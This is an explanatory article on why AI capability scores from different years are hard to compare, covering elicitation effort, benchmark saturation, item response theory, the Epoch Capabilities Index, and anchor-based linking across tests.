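# Comparing AI capability scores across years when testing effort differs

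## What a capability score depends on, and why scores from different years do not line up

An AI capability score summarizes how well an AI model did on a test, usually as the percentage of tasks it got right. Developers publish scores with each new model, and forecasters, governments and safety researchers compare them over time to judge how fast AI is improving. Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict large amounts of text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A score depends on the model, the test, and how hard the testers worked to bring out what the model could do. Tests and testing effort have both changed so much since about 2020 that a score of 40% from 2021 and a score of 40% from 2026 may have very little in common.

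### What goes into a score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, called *items*, with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, a widely used benchmark, has 198 items, all graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so blind guessing scores about 25%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 items. For each one, the model receives a report of a real bug in an open-source Python program, along with the code as it stood at the time, and succeeds if its fix passes automated tests that the model never sees.

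Whoever runs a test has to choose the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, and even a multiple-choice quiz has no standard one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found four different prompts in four public programs for running GPQA Diamond. Some included an instruction to think step by step, while others only called for a letter in a given format. The wording made little difference there. One model scored between 74% and 80% across several prompts and settings, a spread that chance alone could produce on the test's 198 questions.

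For longer tasks a prompt is not enough, so the tester wraps the model in a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it step by step. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, described a range of scaffolds in March 2024. The simplest had a short prompt and two tools, for running shell commands and Python code. The most elaborate had the model propose eight possible actions at every step and kept the one a second model rated highest. Testers also set an *inference budget*, which is the number of tokens or attempts, or the amount of money, that the model may use on a task. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

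*Elicitation* is the name for all of this together: prompts, worked examples, tools, scaffolds, repeated attempts, and sometimes a little extra training before the test. *Elicitation effort* is how much of it went into a given score. With these terms, a score is a function of four things:

$$S = S(\text{model},\ \text{elicitation},\ \text{test},\ \text{scoring rule})$$

A capability score depends on the scoring rule, which can change even when the test items stay the same. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly and gave credit if any submission was right. In runs where models got no feedback on their answers, crediting only the first or last submission lowered the solve rate on most benchmarks. The set of items can also vary under the same benchmark name. Epoch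 AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 items, while OpenAI ran only 477 when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems.

Some differences in elicitation are accidental. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and got different scores. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached the model, so the low, medium and high versions performed identically.

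### How each part has changed since 2020

A benchmark becomes less useful as models improve, because it separates models only while they score in its middle range. As Epoch AI points out in presenting a method for linking benchmarks, a bad model and a terrible one both score near zero (or near the guessing rate), while a very good model and a better one both score near 100%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how this happens item by item, starting with the easy ones. Once every strong model gets those items right, they raise all the strong models' scores without showing which model is ahead.

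The end state is *saturation*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give it a definition with two parts: the top models are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that anyone seems able to reach. Their index takes the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, divides the gap by its standard error, and computes

$$\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

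which is near 1 when the gap is lost in noise. On this measure 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. The count deserves some caution. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error as if a test of $n$ items had only $\sqrt{n}$ of them. Take a 500-item test with a top score of 81% and a fifth-best of 78%. Their formula gives 0.94, in the "very high" band, whereas the ordinary standard error would give 0.25, in the "low" one. Their own check shows the same fragility: only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when they switched to the full item count, although the ranking of benchmarks barely moved. So the ordering is fairly solid and "about half" is a matter of convention. The share of saturated benchmarks also rose with age, from 43% of those under two years old to 55% of those over five, but this trend was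 not statistically significant.

Coding tests show how quickly benchmarks are now replaced. Researchers published the original SWE-bench in 2023, and OpenAI released the cleaned-up Verified version in August 2024. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI dropped the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had audited 138 items that a strong model often failed and found at least 59% of them defective, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 items, mostly because the hidden tests rejected correct fixes. If all of those were impossible to solve, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, which is close to what the leading models already scored.

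OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken as well, and withdrew the recommendation. (With 30% broken and under 20% failed, models must have been passing a fair number of broken tasks. Some of the tests were too lax, which would account for part of it.)

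Testers have also replaced general-knowledge and reasoning tests with harder ones, moving from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to MMLU-Pro and then to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of deliberately difficult questions from experts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that such replacements have different aims and do not fit on a single, unchanging scale of difficulty. GPQA took unusually long to saturate, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May 2026.

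Elicitation has changed at least as much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, is named after the standard technique of its day. The tester put a few solved examples into the prompt, added the new question, and read the model's continuation. The prompt and answer together had to fit into about 2,000 tokens. In March 2024, METR gave its agents 500,000 tokens per task. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the usual budget rose from 100,000 tokens to 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. They allowed 100 million for a simulated attack on a computer network, about 50,000 times GPT-3's limit.

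Developers now also build adjustable effort settings into their products. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model led a demanding coding benchmark "even at medium effort".

Outsiders can easily miss these changes. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified scaffold in February 2026, so its results from before and after that month have the same benchmark name but different elicitation. Academic papers are often worse documented. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and only 18.4% of full-text papers gave the date of the test.

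Model training has moved closer to the tests. One form is contamination, where test items end up in the training data. In 2020 the GPT-3 team checked for it and found 132 items from one language puzzle set in the training text, along with several standard text-prediction benchmarks almost in full. For most tests, though, removing the overlapping items hardly changed the score. In 2026 OpenAI probed three leading models, each from a different company, and all of them could reproduce the official fix or the exact problem wording for some SWE-bench Verified items.

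A subtler form involves no leaked items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean shaping training around the kind of question that benchmarks ask, for example by mixing question-and-answer material into the basic training text. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable. Among 56 openly available models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones that had used the same amount of computing by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When every model got the same extra training on relevant material before the test, the lead almost disappeared. Results on two other benchmarks help to rule out memorised answers as the explanation, because newer models had no advantage on the questions in their original format but gained one when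 the researchers rewrote them as multiple choice.

A model is hard to separate from its elicitation, because training now covers some of what testers used to do. In 2020, testers gave GPT-3 solved examples to show it what sort of answer to give. Current models have learned this in training.

### Customary, equal and best effort

How to handle elicitation when comparing an old model with a new one depends on what the comparison is for.

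A *customary-effort comparison* tests each model with the elicitation that was usual when it was released. Most charts of progress are of this type by default, because their makers use the scores that developers published. It is the right comparison for asking what users could get from AI at the time. A company deciding whether to automate a task had a model and a prompt in 2021, and in 2026 it has a model inside an agent with a large budget. The company does not care how much of the improvement came from the model itself. *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), a study of scaffolds by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, similarly recommends that leaderboard builders who want to measure performance in typical use run models in the scaffold that people will actually use.

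An *equal-effort comparison* gives every model the same elicitation to find out what the model itself contributed. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for this. McFadyen and colleagues also want matched budgets over a wide range, with the score reported as a curve. It is hard to define "the same" elicitation, however, because the names of effort settings do not correspond across products. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), one current model offers only "high" and "max", and another has no mode without reasoning. Even McFadyen and colleagues, who took great care over comparability, ran Anthropic's models on "xhigh" and OpenAI's on "high".

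A shared scaffold may also suit one model better than another. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, improved some models and made others worse. Evaluators rarely divide engineering time evenly between models. METR put most of its 2024 effort into agents built on GPT-4, then largely transferred the same techniques to GPT-3.5. It warned that this may have exaggerated the gap between the two.

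A *best-effort comparison* scores each model using the best elicitation methods now known for it. It is the right comparison for judging the risk an old model poses today. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, the model stays the same while elicitation techniques improve, which is why METR proposed a safety margin in capability tests. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a new way of combining repeated attempts that let a small open model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The paper also reports that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get a model to do over a given period, because the model's maximum capability is becoming too hard to find.

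A best-effort score is therefore always provisional and should be reported with a date. Even the best choice of scaffold is unclear. Claude models did exceptionally well inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the data that Gundlach and colleagues analysed. But METR (2026) reviewed its earlier tests of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and judged that these tools were probably no better than its own general-purpose scaffolds.

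### A worked example

Suppose an old model scores 20% on some benchmark with the elicitation of its day and 40% with today's. A new model scores 45% with the old elicitation and 75% with the new. Everyone agrees on these four numbers. The gain from the old model to the new one still depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
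| Customary effort | 20% | 75% | 55 | 2.5 |
| Equal effort, old elicitation | 20% | 45% | 25 | 1.2 |
| Equal effort, new elicitation | 40% | 75% | 35 | 1.5 |

If today's elicitation is also the best known for both models, the best-effort gain is 35 points too. That gain shrinks if someone finds a better scaffold for the old model but not for the new one.

The last column is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. A score of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or −1.39 in log-odds, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1, or +1.10, so the customary-effort gain is about 2.5. Gundlach and colleagues use this unit because going from 94% to 95% often takes a larger real improvement than gaining one point in the middle of the percentage scale.

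The new model accounts for 25 of the 55 points, a little under half, if both models are tested with the old elicitation, and for 35, almost two thirds, if both are tested with the new. These figures differ by 10 points because better elicitation adds 30 points to the new model's score but only 20 to the old model's. Those 10 points appear only when the new model and the new elicitation are combined, so there is no neutral way to assign them to either. Using log-odds narrows the range but doesn't eliminate it, since the model's share still runs from 48% to 61%. So when new models gain more from effort than old ones, the gain due to the model depends on the level of effort, and no single "effort-free" gain exists.

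Whether the gain from a newer model is the same at every level of testing effort can depend on the unit of measurement as well as on the models. If the new model had scored about 69% with the new elicitation instead of 75%, the new elicitation would have improved both models equally in log-odds. The gain from the newer model would then have been 1.2 at either level of effort. In percentage points, it would still have been 25 at one level and 29 at the other.

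In real cases, extra effort sometimes helps newer models more and sometimes helps older ones more. As in the example, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, and that on FrontierMath the two oldest of their six models stopped improving earlier than most of the later ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the reverse pattern when the effort was extra training. The older models gained more from it, and a 19-point lead on GSM8K shrank to half a point. The kind of effort seems to matter as much as the amount, because a larger budget tends to favour a model that can use it, while extra training favours a model that has not yet had similar training.

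The example was also simpler than most real comparisons, because both models took the same test. Models released about five years apart often share no informative test. The old model scores close to zero on the new benchmarks and the new model has saturated the old ones, so rerunning both with the same scaffold and budget doesn't help. Solving this problem of different tests requires a way to put benchmarks of different difficulty on a common scale. Even a perfect common scale would leave the problem of different effort, because the scale is built from whatever scores the testers produced. Epoch AI acknowledges that under its own method of linking benchmarks, a model's estimated capability can vary with how the testers ran it.

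## Item response theory: placing models and tests on one scale

Examination boards had to make scores from different tests comparable long before AI developers did, because universities compare applicants who sat an exam in different years, and some years' editions are harder than others. A common solution is *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the record of who answered which questions correctly. Researchers who link AI benchmarks use it almost unchanged, treating AI models as the test-takers.

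### Ability, difficulty and slope

A percentage alone doesn't show whether a student is weak and took an easy test or is strong and took a hard one, but the individual answers contain more information. If most of the people who tried both question 7 and question 12 got 7 right and 12 wrong, then question 12 is harder, and someone who gets it right is probably more able. Item response theory applies this reasoning by giving each person a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty. A computer searches for the values that make the observed answers most probable.

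A widely used version is the *two-parameter logistic model*. It gives the chance that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the person's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is the item's slope, which testing specialists call discrimination. The log-odds of a correct answer are $a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$, so the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. With a slope of 2, a person one unit above the item's difficulty has log-odds of 2, or a chance of 88%. The chance is 98% at two units above and 12% at one unit below.

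*Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* (Livingston, 2020) describes two variants of the two-parameter model. The Rasch model gives every item the same slope, and the three-parameter model adds a number for how easily a weak test-taker can guess the answer. According to Livingston, the Rasch model works fairly well most of the time, even though its equal-slope assumption is often false, and the three-parameter model tends to give results very similar to those of the two-parameter model. All three assume that only one characteristic of the test-taker affects the answers. Many real exams mildly violate this assumption, and so do AI benchmarks, since some AI models are better at coding than their other scores would suggest.

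Nobody has to answer every question. In an example from Livingston, one group takes items 1–20 and another takes items 1–10 and 21–30. No one takes both item 15 and item 25, but the ten shared items put all thirty on the same scale.

### From single questions to whole benchmarks

Public AI results seldom include individual answers. Developers and leaderboards usually publish one percentage per model and benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore applied the same curve to whole benchmarks:

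$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%. $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The *sigmoid* function, $\sigma$, is the S-shaped curve from the previous formula. Ho and colleagues chose it because they expected scores to rise roughly in a straight line with capability, but to flatten smoothly where a benchmark is much too hard or much too easy.

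The slope means something slightly different here, because a benchmark is an average over many items. Suppose that every item on a benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 2. A model with capability 1 would score 88%. Now make half the items easier, at difficulty −2, and the other half harder, at +2. The same model gets nearly all of the easy half right but only 12% of the hard half, and its score drops to 56%. The benchmark's curve has become much shallower even though each item separates models as sharply as before. As Ho and colleagues put it, the slope reflects how widely the difficulty of the tasks is spread. (In this extreme case the true curve also has a flat stretch in the middle, which no single sigmoid can reproduce. The benchmark formula is an approximation even when every item follows the item formula exactly.)

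The same improvement in a model can raise its raw scores by different amounts on two equally difficult benchmarks if their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on that scale should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which is more than twice the gain.

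### Two models that share no test

An example with three models and two tests shows how the method compares models that have never taken the same test. Test A is old and easy, test B is new and hard, and for now both have a slope of 2.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | not run |
| Bridge model | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | not run | 50% |

If test A's difficulty is set at 0, model 1's capability is also 0, because it scores 50% on that test. The bridge model's 88% on test A is log-odds of 2, and dividing by the slope places it one unit above the test, at 1. Its 12% on test B is log-odds of −2, so it is one unit below that test's difficulty, which puts test B at 2. Model 3 scores 50% on test B, so it is also at 2, two units above model 1. The formula also fills in the empty cells. Model 1 would have scored about 2% on test B and model 3 about 98% on test A, so running those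 tests would have added little.

The bridge model's score on test B isn't enough to confirm that B has a slope of 2, because it gives one equation, $\alpha_B(1 - D_B) = -2$, with two unknowns. A slope of 1 with a difficulty of 3 fits the 12% score equally well, as does a slope of 4 with a difficulty of 1.5. Model 3's 50% score doesn't help, because it shows only that the model's capability equals B's difficulty, and both are unknown. The gap between models 1 and 3 could therefore be 3 units (if B's slope is 1), 2 units (if it is 2) or 1.5 units (if it is 4). A second bridge model would help determine the slope. If it scored 95% on test A, its capability would be about 1.5, and its score on test B should then be 18% if B's slope is 1, 27% if it is 2, and 50% if it is 4.

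Chance adds further uncertainty. If each test has 100 items and B's slope is known to be 2, the standard error of the two-unit gap is about 0.26, so the true gap could plausibly be from 1.5 to 2.5. More than half of the variance in the gap comes from the bridge model's two scores. A bridge model is most useful when it scores in the middle range on both tests, which is hard to arrange when models nearly saturate one test before they can make progress on the next. If the bridge model had scored 98% on test A instead of 88%, the uncertainty in its position relative to A would have more than doubled.

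### Fixing the zero and the unit

The choice of 0 for test A's difficulty in the example was arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. The unit is also arbitrary, because dividing all capabilities and difficulties by 10 and multiplying all slopes by 10 gives the same predictions. Since all these scales fit the data equally well, the researcher has to fix two numbers by convention.

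Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of short common-sense puzzles, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40, the original GPT-4 has 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* warns that when a scale is fixed by a single item, and that item is estimated imprecisely, its error spreads to all the others. It recommends instead setting the sum of all difficulties to zero and the product of all slopes to one. When Ho and colleagues repeated their fit with other benchmarks in place of WinoGrande, the estimates changed very little. Epoch AI's current fit nevertheless uses the sum and product constraints.

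For publication, Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the results so that two familiar models get round numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of any model

$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

Exam boards also rescale ability estimates by multiplying them by one number and adding another. With the values from Ho and colleagues, one of their units would equal about 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which of two Claude 3.5 Sonnet releases is used. The conversion is approximate because their GPT-5 value is for high effort, while *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies medium. Slopes shrink by the same factor, which is why WeirdML's slope is only 0.08.

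GPT-5 is therefore not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C. Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and recommends comparing differences. Comparing scores from different indices also requires converting them to the same scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, adapts the ECI method for its own index but sets the model Kimi K2.7 at 0 and makes ten points equal to one unit of log-odds. A score of 20 on that index is therefore not equivalent to an ECI of 20.

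### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest came from outside sources. To keep the links between benchmarks strong, they dropped any model with three or fewer scores, and they left the sparse data from before 2023 out of their main analysis.

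The fit has to find one capability per model and two numbers per benchmark, less the two that convention fixes, which makes 253 unknowns. It looks for the values that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on large values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity to minimise for its earlier, closely related version of the index:

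$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\text{predicted}_n - \text{observed}_n)^2 + \frac{0.1}{M+2B-2}\left(\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\alpha_b^2 + D_b^2) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} C_m^2\right)$$

$N$ is the number of scores, $M$ the number of models and $B$ the number of benchmarks. The second term, called *regularization*, keeps numbers that the data barely constrain from taking extreme values. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the multiplier is about 0.0004, so moving a difficulty from 0 to 1 adds as much to the quantity being minimized as missing one score by two percentage points. Informative data easily outweigh a penalty of that size.

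The fit gives each model a single capability number. In ten-fold cross-validation, it explained about 86% of the variance in held-out scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Much of that variance exists because some benchmarks are easier than others. Within individual benchmarks, the fit explained an average of 71% of the variance for those with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These are good results for such a simple formula, but in the middle of a benchmark with slope 1, a 10-point error corresponds to 0.4 units of capability, well over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A single benchmark therefore gives a poor estimate of a model's capability, and the method depends on averaging over several. The models in this dataset had about seven scores each.

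Ho and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with a *clipped linear* curve, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variance, against the sigmoid's 86.4%. The fits are too close to tell which shape is right, but the choice changes the estimated distances between models. In the three-model example, if the straight lines are as steep as the sigmoid is at its midpoint (50 percentage points per unit), the bridge model is 0.76 units above model 1 and 0.76 below model 3. The same scores then give a total gap of 1.5 units instead of 2.

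As an outside check, the researchers compared their capability values with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a human expert needs for tasks that a given model has a 50% chance of completing. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models, and it explained 85% of the variance among the rest. In the same test, the 18 single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. The combined scale and the time horizons therefore seem to measure something in common, though both rely on similar kinds of technical task. The check is no longer fully independent for the current ECI, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks that go into it.

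### How Epoch AI builds the index now

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports values for 264 models, all released in 2023 or later. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and WinoGrande, it uses scores that developers reported.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch also corrects for known benchmark errors. The first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of the problems in its lower tiers, so a raw 40% on those tiers counts as 70%. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, Epoch uses the highest. The index includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10% and 90%, which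 excludes models tested only on benchmarks far too easy or too hard for them.

Since the paper, Epoch AI has switched to fitting a *Bayesian* model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of the plausible capability values, with a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to them.

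Under least squares, a five-point miss counts the same at 95% as at 50%. The new Bayesian model assumes less noise near the ends of the range. If a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 points near 50%, the assumed scatter at 95% is about 4 points. High and low scores therefore have more influence than before. A rough calculation from the two error models suggests that a score of 95% used to contain about 4% as much information about capability as a score of 50%, and now contains about 19% as much. This is sensible if a score of 100% is actually achievable. But if a benchmark has undetected broken items, strong models' failures on them will count as evidence about capability.

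*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, suggests adding a ceiling to each benchmark so that the fit does not treat saturation as extreme difficulty. The project, which later split capability into several skills, had a table that was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker, partly because it entered each reasoning setting of a model separately. Eight of its older question-answering benchmarks had no results from any model released after mid-2024, so their links to 2026 pass through intermediate models, like test A's link to model 3 in the example.

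Epoch AI fits all models and tests together, so new data can change a model's ECI value even if nobody has retested that model. A new result on test B, for example, would shift test B and every model whose position depends on it. Anyone quoting an ECI value should give its date, and a trend line should use values from a single run of the fit.

### Weaknesses of the benchmark formula

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest tests. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for such tests are probably too high, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Suppose the best models have a capability of 2.6 and score 2% on a new benchmark. Its difficulty is about 4.5 if its slope is 2, and about 3.6 if its slope is 4, but the 2% scores can't show which slope is right. If a new model then scores 20%, this benchmark alone would put it 1.25 units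 ahead of the old frontier in the first case and 0.63 in the second. The model's scores on other tests will reduce the error. But a new frontier model has often saturated many of those tests, so the hard benchmark strongly affects the estimate just when people most want to know how big the jump was. *FrontierCS 2* has a related problem within a single benchmark. Its median task is about as hard as its strongest agent can manage, and it does not rank individual tasks because their difficulties are too uncertain.

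The fit also counts each benchmark score once, however many items are behind it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore practically doubles its weight, although the underlying answers are the same. If a model's results point to a capability of 2 on one benchmark and 3 on another, with equal slopes, the fit will settle near 2.5. Splitting the second benchmark in two moves the estimate to about 2.7. This affects Epoch AI's list, which has separate entries for FrontierMath's lower tiers and its hardest tier, and for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. There is a good reason to separate these pairs, because they differ in difficulty. Still, how much mathematics or puzzle-solving contributes to "general capability" depends partly on how benchmark makers package their tests.

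The formula has no term for elicitation, which is its most serious weakness for comparisons across years. It explains each score using only the model and the test, so any effect of prompts, tools or budget goes into the existing parameters or the noise. Where it goes depends on which models received the extra effort. Suppose a better scaffold adds 1 to a model's log-odds on test B in the three-model example.

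If testers use the scaffold for every model, the bridge model scores 27% instead of 12%, and model 3 scores 73% instead of 50%. The fit then places test B at 1.5 instead of 2 and leaves model 3 at 2. Effort that helps every model equally on a test makes the test look easier but doesn't distort the comparison between models.

If they use it only for model 3, the fit places model 3 at 2.5, just as it would if the model were more capable. If they use it only for the bridge model, test B moves down to 1.5 and model 3 moves down by the same amount. The gap between models 1 and 3 then shrinks by a quarter, although neither model's score has changed.

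Real data mix all three cases. Epoch AI's own tests come closest to uniform effort. Many of the outside sources Ho and colleagues used have different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark. Where effort has grown with release date, newer models' fitted capability scores will tend to include the gain from that extra effort, as in a customary-effort comparison. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks does not remove this effect, because the newer model may have had more effort on most of them.

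### Fitting item by item

Some of these problems would disappear if researchers could fit the two-parameter model to individual answers, as its inventors intended. Splitting a benchmark would then change nothing, since the items would be the same. Running only part of a benchmark, as OpenAI did with 477 items from SWE-bench Verified and Epoch AI did with 484, would matter much less, because the model would estimate each item's difficulty and allow for the missing items. Researchers could often spot broken items, because strong models would fail them as often as weak ones.

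Item-level fitting still requires deciding how much each benchmark should count. MMLU has about 16,000 questions and GPQA Diamond has 198, so a fit that treated every answer equally would give MMLU about 80 times as much weight.

A bigger obstacle is that most item-level data are missing. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces item-level results, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average. Ho and colleagues gave this as their reason for using whole-benchmark scores, which let them cover a far wider range of tests. The 2026 paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Even OpenEval has few responses per item by the standards of educational testing. Livingston's rule of thumb is at least 250 responses per item for the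 two-parameter model and 150 for the Rasch model. In AI testing each model is one test-taker, and OpenEval's datasets cover between 11 and 252 models, so only the best-covered could reach 250. Evaluators also can't add hundreds of frontier models from 2021 the way an exam board can recruit more students.

*Messier* (2026), a collection of results from AI agents, applied the Rasch model to item-level data from individual attempts at tasks. Its ranking of 74 models closely followed the published ECI ranking, although the two rankings cover different mixes of benchmarks. This suggests that using whole-benchmark scores instead of item-level data does not badly distort the order of models. The comparison used only ranks, so it is weaker evidence about the distances between models.

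In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item-level models to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of those benchmarks, they could estimate a model's full score from about ten items, chosen one at a time based on the model's earlier answers, which reduced the amount of testing by 97–99%. If the same holds for capability benchmarks, filling in missing scores for older models would take much less testing, at least for models that can still be run.

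Individual answers alone are not enough to estimate the missing term for elicitation. For each model and benchmark, *Messier* keeps the results from the scaffold with the highest success rate, then leaves the scaffold out of the calculation. To estimate the effect of effort, a researcher needs the same model's answers under several known set-ups. OpenEval's format can record the model's configuration and tools with each response, but these fields are useful only if testers fill them in.

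## Anchor tasks: linking old and new tests, and what happens when the link shifts

A capability scale can cover several years only if testers used the same task, whole test or model in more than one of them. This shared element is called an *anchor*, and testing specialists call the use of anchors to tie two scales together *linking*. In the three-model example, the bridge model was the anchor between tests A and B. Every distance calculated across that link relied on the assumption that the bridge model took both tests under the same conditions.

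### Ways of linking two tests

In a *common-item* design, two groups take different tests that share some questions, as in Livingston's example. Exam boards use this design because last year's students have left. In AI testing, a benchmark that testers run on both old and new models serves as the shared questions.

In a *common-test-taker* design, the same people take both tests. Students learn between sittings, whereas an AI model with unchanged weights is as capable in 2026 as it was in 2024, so it should make a better anchor than any student. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that developers typically stop serving a model version after about sixteen months. After that, outsiders can rerun it only if its weights are public.

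With either kind of data, the analyst can fit all periods at once, as Ho and colleagues did. This uses all the information, but a few new scores can change the estimates for old models and tests. Alternatively, the analyst can fit the anchors first and hold their difficulties and slopes fixed while placing everything else. New scores then can't change the link between the years, but any fault in an anchor affects every estimate that depends on it.

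### What a good anchor needs

An anchor task has to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones in both periods. On an anchor with 100 items and a slope of 2, one extra mistake lowers a model's estimated capability by 0.02 units if the model scores 50%, but by 0.2 units if it scores 98%. When an anchor is nearly saturated, a few chance mistakes therefore produce large differences in estimated capability between years.

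An anchor task's content and scoring also have to stay the same. SWE-bench Verified can't simply continue the original SWE-bench trend line, because the clean-up changed which items the test contains.

Finally, the items have to stay out of training data. Suppose a model would honestly score 50% on an anchor but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the items. It gets all of those right and half of the rest, so its score rises to 60%. On an anchor with a slope of 1, this adds 0.4 units to the model's apparent capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, so the memorised answers would look like about nine months of progress. (Averaging over other benchmarks would dilute the error.)

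Few benchmarks meet all these conditions for long, because they saturate, and the longer a public test is used, the more chances its items have to enter training data.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

A link can fail even when nobody changes the questions. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks reading and other skills over time by testing samples of American 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. Its 1986 results showed steep drops in reading scores since 1984 among the 9- and 17-year-olds, but not the 13-year-olds.

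*Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that NAEP's officials did not believe the drops were real. Test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar, and the director said a real decline of this size would have been obvious to everyone. NAEP's officials held back their report on reading trends and looked for other explanations, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day of testing.

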